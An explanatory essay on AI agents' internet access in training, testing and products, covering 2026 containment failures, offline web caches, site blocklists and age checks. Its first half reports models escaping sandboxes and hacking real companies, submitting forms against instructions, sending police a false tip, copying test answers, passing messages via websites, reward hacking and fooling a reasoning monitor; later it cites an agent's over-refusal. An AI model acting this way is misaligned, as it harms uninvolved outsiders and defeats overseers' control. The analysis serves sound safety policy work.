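In December 2021 OpenAI published a paper on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and quoting the pages it found. WebGPT could send queries to Microsoft's Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms. OpenAI wrote that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a respectable source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior once the model discovered it. OpenAI judged WebGPT far too weak to get around its restrictions, but argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher burden of proof for safety, even during training.

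WebGPT's live internet access appalled some people who worried about advanced AI. One critic wrote that keeping an AI off the internet was rule number one, and that even someone with no interest in AI safety should understand why. Another person replied that live access could be a fatal mistake with a sufficiently advanced system, but that there had to be a line between safe and unsafe systems, and OpenAI had at least explained why it thought WebGPT was on the safe side. The same person suggested that if several groups consider a risky experiment, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

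OpenAI's judgement about WebGPT itself was reasonable, given how little the model could do. Its Wikipedia example proved relevant, because by 2026 models could fill in forms.

### Reading that acts on the world

When a model requests a live page, the web address can carry data out, and the request can also affect the site. Web conventions distinguish requests that fetch a page from requests that submit something, but sites don't have to follow them. For instance, following a link in an email can cancel a subscription, so a model can change something when it seems to be only reading.

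Training multiplies these effects. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a task at once and each copy opens the same small site 50 times, the site receives 50,000 requests, perhaps within minutes. Its owner may struggle to tell this traffic from an attack.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times, apparently predicting that another confirmation page would appear.

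The same model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The model wrote in the tip that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it. Anthropic did not find the submission until 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

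Agents can also use public web pages to pass information between runs that developers meant to keep separate. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that OpenAI's agents used obscure websites to communicate with each other. When one agent leaves a message on a site and another reads it, the message enters the second agent's context. The developer's records may not show the connection unless someone compares the two runs.

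### Test answers on the web

Researchers often publish their tests so that others can repeat them, and the answers may be online as well. Suppose model A can solve 60% of a test's questions by itself and finds published answers to a quarter of the rest, so it scores 70%. Model B can solve 65% and looks nothing up, so it scores 65%. Model A gets the higher score even though it can solve fewer questions by itself, and nobody can tell this from the scores alone.

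InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round the limits of its test environment and copied answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Copying an answer from the internet spoils one measurement if it happens in a test, but in training it can also change the model. A program that rewards correct answers usually gives a copied answer the same reward as one the model worked out. If copying takes fewer steps or succeeds more often, training will favour searching for answers to copy. The model may then generalise this behaviour and get round other tasks instead of doing them.

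Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of whether cheating learned in training leads to other misbehavior. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, which were automatically scored tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. They then gave it simulated cybersecurity tests, in which another language model made up the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model behaved considerably better before this training, which is good evidence that the flawed tasks caused the change. The experiment concerned cheating in general, so it does not show how much harm copied answers alone would do.

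In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that included cheating and broken tasks. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects these flaws contributed to the incidents it reported that summer, but does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

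### The incidents of 2026

Testers deliberately gave internet access to some of the models that caused harm. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute then began building controls on when agents can go online, and monitoring meant to block malicious agents in real time. In most of Anthropic's October cases, the models were also meant to have internet access, although some got round narrower limits. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when an error interrupted its work, and it exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish the calculation. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal.

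In other tests, someone had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic found four such incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model was given a fictional target to break into and wrongly told that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database. InfoCom reports that a similar error let Meta's Muse Spark break into another company.

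In OpenAI's best-known incidents, by contrast, the models got online despite restrictions. In July the company disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. On 20 September another model exploited a configuration error to get out of a training environment that was supposed to be offline. This case also involved a human mistake, but the model had to find a way through, whereas the Claude models in the partner's exercises already had an open connection.

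Checking the settings before each test would have prevented the partner's incidents, as Anthropic says. It would not stop a model that finds a flaw nobody knew about, and it does not help when a tester opens the internet connection on purpose. Safety then depends on the model's own restraint and on monitoring.

The companies' main responses came within four months. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* covers Anthropic's October decision, and ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement from later that month.

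| Date in 2026 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic stops all cybersecurity evaluations while it reviews past ones | Anthropic |
| August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned reinforcement runs still on hold | Fortune |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses frontier training to strengthen containment | ETV Bharat |
| 9 October | Anthropic extends its ban on live access to all internal evaluations | The Tribune |
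| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it trains all frontier models without live access | ETV Bharat |

OpenAI had removed live internet access from frontier training before 20 September, when a model escaped from the offline system. The pause therefore led to a stronger barrier around that existing system.

Serious incidents were rare per run, which made them hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of the six. The rate among runs that had a connection must be higher, but the company has not said how many runs did. It found the fourth incident later, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million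 transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. That search found no further cases of similar severity.

### How an offline copy of the web works

A developer builds an offline web cache by running a crawler, which downloads pages and stores each one under its address. Other software then makes an index that lists the stored pages containing each word. When a model searches, the search tool uses this index instead of a live search engine. When the model opens a result, the tool looks up the address and returns the saved copy, or an error if there is none.

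A model can still practise a good deal this way. It can rewrite a failed query, compare sources that disagree and follow links between stored pages. A fixed cache even has some advantages over the live web. Two models tested a month apart can search the same pages, so their scores are easier to compare, and a developer can delete pages that contain test answers. (Someone has to find those pages first, because a crawler copies them along with everything else.)

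The most obvious drawback of using a cache instead of live access is that pages may be out of date. OpenAI also sells cached search to organisations that use ChatGPT, and its help page, *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, describes its limits. Pages may be old or missing because a site blocks crawlers, requires a login, builds its pages with scripts, or is new or little visited. OpenAI does not promise to refresh any particular page, and results may not show when OpenAI saved the page. This product is separate from the training system, but much the same obstacles affect any crawler.

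Small gaps in a cache add up in long tasks. If a cache holds 95% of the pages that models need, and the gaps fall at random, a task that depends on ten particular pages will be complete only about 60% of the time. A developer can drop the incomplete tasks, but the remaining tasks will rely disproportionately on popular, stable sites that are easy to copy. Leaving the incomplete tasks in may be worse, because they could encourage agents to escape the test, which the cache is meant to prevent. Anthropic warns that agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it, which makes them more likely to go outside the limits of the test.

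A saved page also cannot respond. A saved copy of an online shop can show a price, but it cannot take an order or report that an item has sold out. To let models practise such tasks, developers have to build working imitations, which cover only the situations their programmers thought of. An imitation is also a weak safeguard if the model can still reach the live web. In one of Anthropic's October cases, an unreleased model was supposed to work on a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model instead submitted the real form, which it could not have reached from a sealed environment.

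Models may also doubt that anything they see is real. During the partner's exercises, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's internal research model tested its surroundings at length and concluded that it had reached a full replica of the internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript. When they reran Mythos 5 with stronger hints that the systems were real, its actions changed little, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof.

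Nobody has shown that offline training makes models assume websites are imitations, but a model trained for months on imitation websites has some reason to expect more of them. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model can follow the first instruction whatever it believes about its surroundings. The second is a claim that may be false, which could give the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

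Saved pages can still contain false claims or prompt injections, but a hijacked model cannot send private data to a live site unless the barrier fails. After the September escape, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its training environment. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors, but they found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that isolate agents, and hidden ways for agents to communicate. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen the system and has reserved computing power to keep attacking it.

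### The dispute over cost and benefit

The strictest form of isolation, an air gap, disconnects a computer from all outside networks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this would be very expensive for AI data centres. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he argued that companies would in effect have to move their research teams into the data centres, wherever those were. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden if only one company did this.

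This objection applies less to what OpenAI later announced. The company blocks its models from reaching the live web, which does not by itself require researchers to work beside the machines. But the barrier depends on a lot of software being set up correctly, and the September escape happened because one part was misconfigured.

Even this weaker isolation is hard to maintain. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that almost every post on X drew five to ten comments telling the company to just disconnect its models. The engineer explained that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly build and change the environments, but still considered the problem tractable. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped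 research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and had to review each type of work separately before restarting it.

Some security specialists raise another objection, that sealed tests may fail to show what a model can do. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, said in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that measuring a model's abilities means getting as close as possible to the actual threat. Lahav and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, which could include the internet. Irregular has a stake in the debate because its business is testing models and its own configuration errors gave some of them internet access. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thinks the question is moot because models are already being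 tested on the internet, on purpose or by accident.

Lahav's point is stronger for some tests than for others. A tester can build a company network inside the sandbox to find out whether a model can break into it. A sealed test mainly leaves out outside help, such as a newly published description of a software flaw. A model that succeeds without such help is clearly capable, but one that fails might still succeed online, so low scores in sealed tests are weak evidence that a model is safe. Developers who avoid the live web altogether also leave customers to discover how a model behaves there, though by then the model should have its full safeguards.

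Live tests mostly endanger outsiders who never agreed to them. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warned that there may be victims nobody knows about. The Philadelphia tip offers some support for this warning, since neither the police nor Anthropic recognised it for ten weeks. This is a good reason to make isolation the default and ask testers to justify each exception.

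Anthropic's rules for outside testers take roughly this approach. Cybersecurity tests run without internet access by default, and testers must verify the settings before every evaluation. If a test of an unreleased model needs the web, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. OpenAI also leaves room for exceptions, saying that live access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

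An open letter published in October, whose signatories include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asks for something similar across the industry. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, they want developers to start by air-gapping models capable of cyberattacks. An international body would then set standards for giving models wider access more safely, record containment failures and eventually publish them. Common rules would also answer part of Adler's objection, because no company would carry the burden alone. But such rules may be hard to get, because the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation and prefers a voluntary code, as NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes.

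Both companies describe their restrictions as temporary. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said how good they must be. Anthropic will keep its restrictions until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Its new blocking tools stopped all the October cases in the company's own tests, but the company already knew about those cases. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that this was a simulation.

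## Limiting which sites an AI agent may open

Developers can keep a model off the live web during training, but customers buy a browsing agent because it can use the web. The companies that sell these agents instead limit which sites the agents may open. The developer sets some of these limits, and the customer and the customer's employer set the rest.

### One request and its checks

Suppose a nurse asks Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, whether a heart drug has sexual side effects. A search finds a thread on a forum where patients discuss their sex lives, and Claude tries to open the thread.

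The first check is Anthropic's list, which blocks adult sites and sites known for pirated content. The nurse cannot approve an exception, so if Anthropic has wrongly listed the forum as an adult site, the agent cannot open it.

The employer can add its own allowlist and blocklist, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist. If the clinic uses Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, Claude cannot open any site until an administrator allows specific sites or changes the default. These lists restrict only the agent, so an employee who types a blocked address into Claude's built-in browser still gets the page, with a warning banner, but Claude's tools do not work on it.

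The next limit is the nurse's own permission. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that lists the sites it wants to use and must ask again before using others. In automatic mode, Claude reviews its own actions and stops only if one looks unsafe. The third mode skips both approvals and automatic checks. Automatic mode is the default in the current side panel, so the nurse would probably never have to decide about the forum.

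If the page loads, a classifier scans it for prompt injections. The scan can protect the agent from the page, but by then the site's server has already received the request.

Logs let people find out later what an agent did, but they don't control which sites it may open. Claude in Chrome keeps a history of permissions, and Google marks the pages its agent visited in the user's Chrome history. Some logs omit a lot. According to *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it has since withdrawn, the compliance logs for business customers included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions.

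OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the company's current agent signs its requests. A site can therefore also recognise the agent and refuse it.

A visit is therefore unsanctioned if any of these parties has refused it, or if it needed an approval that nobody gave. The nurse's permission does not make a visit acceptable when the clinic has blocked the site. However, the agent breaks no rule by opening an adult site that is missing from Anthropic's list, even though Anthropic would have wanted to block it. A better list would prevent that visit, but it would not stop an agent from getting round a refusal.

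### What the three companies restrict

In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked financial sites outright, along with adult and pirated content. Claude now asks for permission before opening financial sites, but *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, a page by Anthropic, still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites blocked by default. Either that page is out of date or Anthropic still blocks some financial sites. Anthropic also still blocks adult sites, and it admits that its lists probably miss some sites in each category.

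OpenAI has become less specific about which sites its agents cannot open. Its *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) said that Operator, an early browsing agent, could not open many gambling sites, adult entertainment sites, or drug and gun retailers. Six months later, its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentioned only "certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities". OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose agent can use a browser on a remote computer. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes permissions for individual sites and lists no blocked categories. OpenAI may still block adult sites without announcing it.

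Google mainly uses the task to limit which sites its agent may open. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design with two lists of sites for each task. The agent can only read sites on the first list, but can also click and type on sites on the second. Before the agent opens a new site, a separate model that is not shown any web content checks whether the site is relevant to the task. An agent shopping for T-shirts should therefore be unable to open an adult site, but relevance would not be a reason to refuse if the user had asked for that site.

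The design would also hide parts of a page that come from unrelated sites, such as an explicit advert on a news page. A blocklist that checked only the page's main address would miss the advert. But the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* now says the agent will keep to relevant sites, but does not say whether Google has added the list of sites the agent may only read.

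The table compares the rules in the companies' current help pages.

| | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini's auto browse in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sites | Blocked | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Financial sites | Claude asks first | Same rule as any new site | Gemini asks first if the data is highly sensitive |
| Other new sites | Depends on the permission mode | ChatGPT asks first by default | Must be relevant to the task |

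Users of ChatGPT's cloud browser can also let ChatGPT review addresses itself, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

### What a blocklist misses

Suppose an organisation's agents request 10,000 pages, 50 of them on adult sites. A blocklist that covers 95% of those 50 requests lets two or three through. If each of the 50 has an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is about a 92% chance that at least one does.

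In practice, misses are less evenly spread, because a list works site by site. If all 50 requests for adult pages go to one site that the list has missed, all 50 get through. A list that contains 95% of known adult sites can also cover a smaller share of requests, since agents may follow links to new or obscure sites. Lists also include some ordinary sites by mistake. If those sites receive 0.5% of the other 9,950 requests, the list blocks about 50 harmless pages, slightly more than the number of adult pages it stops.

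Forums that mix acceptable and unacceptable material are a bigger problem. OpenAI's site rules apply to an origin (the protocol, host and port at the start of a web address), according to *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. A forum's gardening and pornography sections usually share an origin, so the administrator has to allow both or block both. A blogging service that gives each blog its own subdomain is easier to deal with, because a rule can name one blog.

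Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests go to a large forum where 3% of the requested pages are sexual, 50 still go to adult sites, and the remaining 8,950 go to ordinary sites. The table compares a blocklist that covers 95% of requests to adult sites, with no false alarms, to an allowlist that covers 90% of requests to ordinary sites.

| Rule | Sexual pages opened | Other pages refused |
|---|---|---|
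| Blocklist that omits the forum | 32 or 33 | 0 |
| Blocklist that includes the forum | 2 or 3 | 970 |
| Allowlist that includes the forum | 30 | 895 |
| Allowlist that omits the forum | 0 | 1,865 |

If the blocklist omits the forum, the agent opens about 12 times as many sexual pages there as on the adult sites the list misses. Raising the list's coverage of adult sites from 95% to 100% would barely reduce the total number of sexual pages the agent opens.

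If an allowlist omits a site that somebody needs, that person can ask the administrator to add it. Omissions from a blocklist are harder to catch because they let unwanted pages through, often without anyone noticing. An allowlist works well for an agent that only updates invoices in one accounting program, but poorly for open-ended research, where nobody can list the useful sites in advance.

Checking individual pages would work better on the forum. A classifier that caught 90% of the sexual pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would let through three sexual pages and block about ten harmless ones. The classifier would have to check pictures as well as text, because Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in. But the page scans that Anthropic and Google describe are meant to catch prompt injections and scams, so a sexual page with no hidden instructions could pass them.

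### Do the reasons for blocking hold up?

Companies could have several reasons for keeping agents off adult sites, and the evidence for them differs.

Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's data, but an agent that can read both sites may carry data between them, and a hostile page can exploit this. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers used this weakness to steal data through ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since retired. They also report that the conditions for the attack exist in Google's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's agents if a prompt injection succeeds.

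However, these attacks do not depend on a page's subject. When Google tests its agent, it prioritises attacks in advertisements and social media posts, since these can reach many people. An adult site may carry plenty of both, but so do many sites that no company blocks. Blocking sites by category is therefore a rather crude defence against hostile pages, and limits on what the agent can do after reading a page would help on every site.

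Companies may also want to avoid legal trouble. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says its blocks are meant to keep the agent away from sites that could enable activities OpenAI prohibits. That purpose explains a block on illegal drug sellers better than one on legal adult entertainment. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI also instructed Operator to refuse tasks involving song lyrics, alcohol, weapons and gambling. He guessed that lyrics were included because the music industry is quick to sue. Fear of lawsuits could also explain the block on pirated content, but this is an outsider's inference about motives.

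Protecting young users is a better reason for restricting adult sites, but it does not require the same rule for everyone. OpenAI's *Browsing the Web with ChatGPT Atlas* describes a search setting that adults in some countries could switch off to see explicit links. For users under 18, it stayed on unless a linked parent account changed it. The setting applied to search results shown to a person, and a company might reasonably set stricter limits for an agent that can also click and buy. Still, it shows that a developer can set different rules for adults and children if it knows which users are which.

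Adult pages could also harm the model itself. Any direct effect should end with the conversation, but until then the page could change the model's answers. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, pages made small models more willing to help with harmful requests mainly when the page and the request were about the same subject. By analogy, an erotic story might make a model more willing to write explicit material when asked, but there is much less reason to expect it to make the model worse at an unrelated task, such as booking a train.

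OpenAI tested its 2025 agent by giving the model combinations of text and images that broke the company's rules, then checking whether the output was unsafe. For erotic material, 99.4% of outputs passed, compared with 98.2% for o3, an earlier model. This is reassuring about refusals, but the test did not compare erotic images with harmless ones or measure whether the images affected the model's later work on other subjects.

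A more direct experiment would give an agent the same ordinary tasks after an adult page and after a neutral page of similar length. Researchers could compare its accuracy, refusals and tone, then repeat the tasks in a new conversation to see whether any effect had carried over through stored memory. A lasting difference would be a good reason to block adult sites, but the results so far provide little support for blocking them.

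The effect could last longer if a developer later trained on what the agent saw. OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent saved screenshots of pages, which the company could use to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. In experiments, Friedrich and colleagues found that sexual images in training data make an image generator more likely to produce unsafe pictures. But a developer can protect the model by removing such screenshots before training, without stopping the agent from visiting the pages.

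### Work that needs blocked sites

Some people have good reasons to send an agent to sites that a category list blocks. A moderator might want help sorting hundreds of reports about sexual posts. Someone too embarrassed to ask a doctor might want an agent to compare advice on a sexual problem, and the most useful discussion could be on a forum that the list treats as pornography. Researchers also need to visit adult sites to check whether the sites follow the law. *Report on the use of age assurance*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that the country's ten most popular pornography sites all now have age checks, as do most of the top 100. An agent could repeat such a survey every week if its developer didn't block the sites.

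Anthropic describes an organisation's lists as an addition to its own safeguards, so a moderation team cannot count on an allowlist to unblock an adult site. The team could use a different tool, but it might have weaker protection against prompt injection.

An overly cautious model can also get in the way of ordinary work. OpenAI deliberately made Operator quick to refuse. On the part of a standard test that checks for unnecessary refusals, Operator passed 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. The test measured the model's refusals, not its blocklist, but either can prevent a user from getting help with a legitimate task.

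A narrow exception would be safer than lifting the block. An administrator could allow one named site for one task, let the agent read but not click or type, and record every page it opened. OpenAI's business controls already let an administrator block uploads and downloads on a particular site and limit an approval to a single turn of a conversation. Google's planned read-only list would suit a moderator well, because the agent could sort posts without being able to reply.

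### Age checks when an agent visits for a person

Age checks are designed for visitors who will see the page themselves. An AI agent has no age, and it may be working for a user who never visits the site.

In the UK, Ofcom has required sites that publish their own pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since January 2025. *The Safety Net* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bristows, says the check must come at the point of entry, before a visitor can view any pornographic content. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), ticking a box no longer counts, but methods such as estimating age from a face or checking a credit card may. The duty also applies to services where users post material, if those services allow pornography and children are likely to use them, according to PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance for the Online Safety*.

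An agent in the user's own browser may never face the age check. If an adult has already proved their age and stayed signed in, the site treats the agent's request like any other from that account. ChatGPT's cloud browser starts without the user's cookies or sign-ins, so the site should ask for proof of age. The user can then take over the remote browser, complete the check and hand control back. OpenAI keeps sign-ins active for later tasks until they expire, so an agent might return to the site much later without another check.

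Concordium's *Age Assurance just became the Internet’s New Access Layer* considers whether an agent should inherit the age status of the person who controls it. Concordium has a commercial interest in age checks, but it rightly objects that an agent can keep opening restricted pages on many services while nobody is watching. Inheritance also fails if the person instructing the agent is not the one who passed the check, as when a child uses a parent's account.

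A remote browser can also get round restrictions on a child's own device. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) points out that limits enforced by a device work only on devices set up to enforce them. A cloud browser opens the page on a computer in a data centre, so a phone that a parent has restricted may detect only a conversation with ChatGPT.

The signature on ChatGPT's requests proves that they came from OpenAI's agent, but it does not prove that the user is an adult. A site could refuse all such agents, which would protect children but also block the moderator and the researcher.

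Even if a site checks ages correctly, an agent can pass on what it reads there. If an agent opens an adult page using a parent's sign-in and a child asks it to describe the page, the site has met its duty at the point of entry, but the child still receives the content. The company that runs the agent therefore has to know the user's age too. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell stricter checks, complains in *AI needs more than Age Inference to protect kids* (2026) that all the major AI assistants rely mainly on guessing a user's age or asking for it. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of chatbot age limits, reports that the companies' own policies usually bar children but take effect only when the company knows a user's age.

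The user's age matters more as companies open these products to teenagers. An earlier Google help page listed a minimum age of 18 for Gemini in Chrome. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* now includes instructions for parents to turn it off for supervised children aged 13 or older, but this does not show that those children can use the agent features.

A better arrangement would tie the proof of age to the person and ask for it again when the agent reaches a restricted site. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) describes reusable credentials that can confirm someone's age without making them upload identity documents again, and ways to link the result to the right person, such as a passkey or a fingerprint. In a "double-blind" version, the age-checking service does not learn which site the user wants to visit, and the site does not learn who the user is. An agent could pause at a restricted site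 until the user confirmed with a passkey, then lose access when the task ended. These pauses would interrupt long tasks, and the arrangement would work only if sites and agent developers accepted the same credentials. Common standards for that are still developing.
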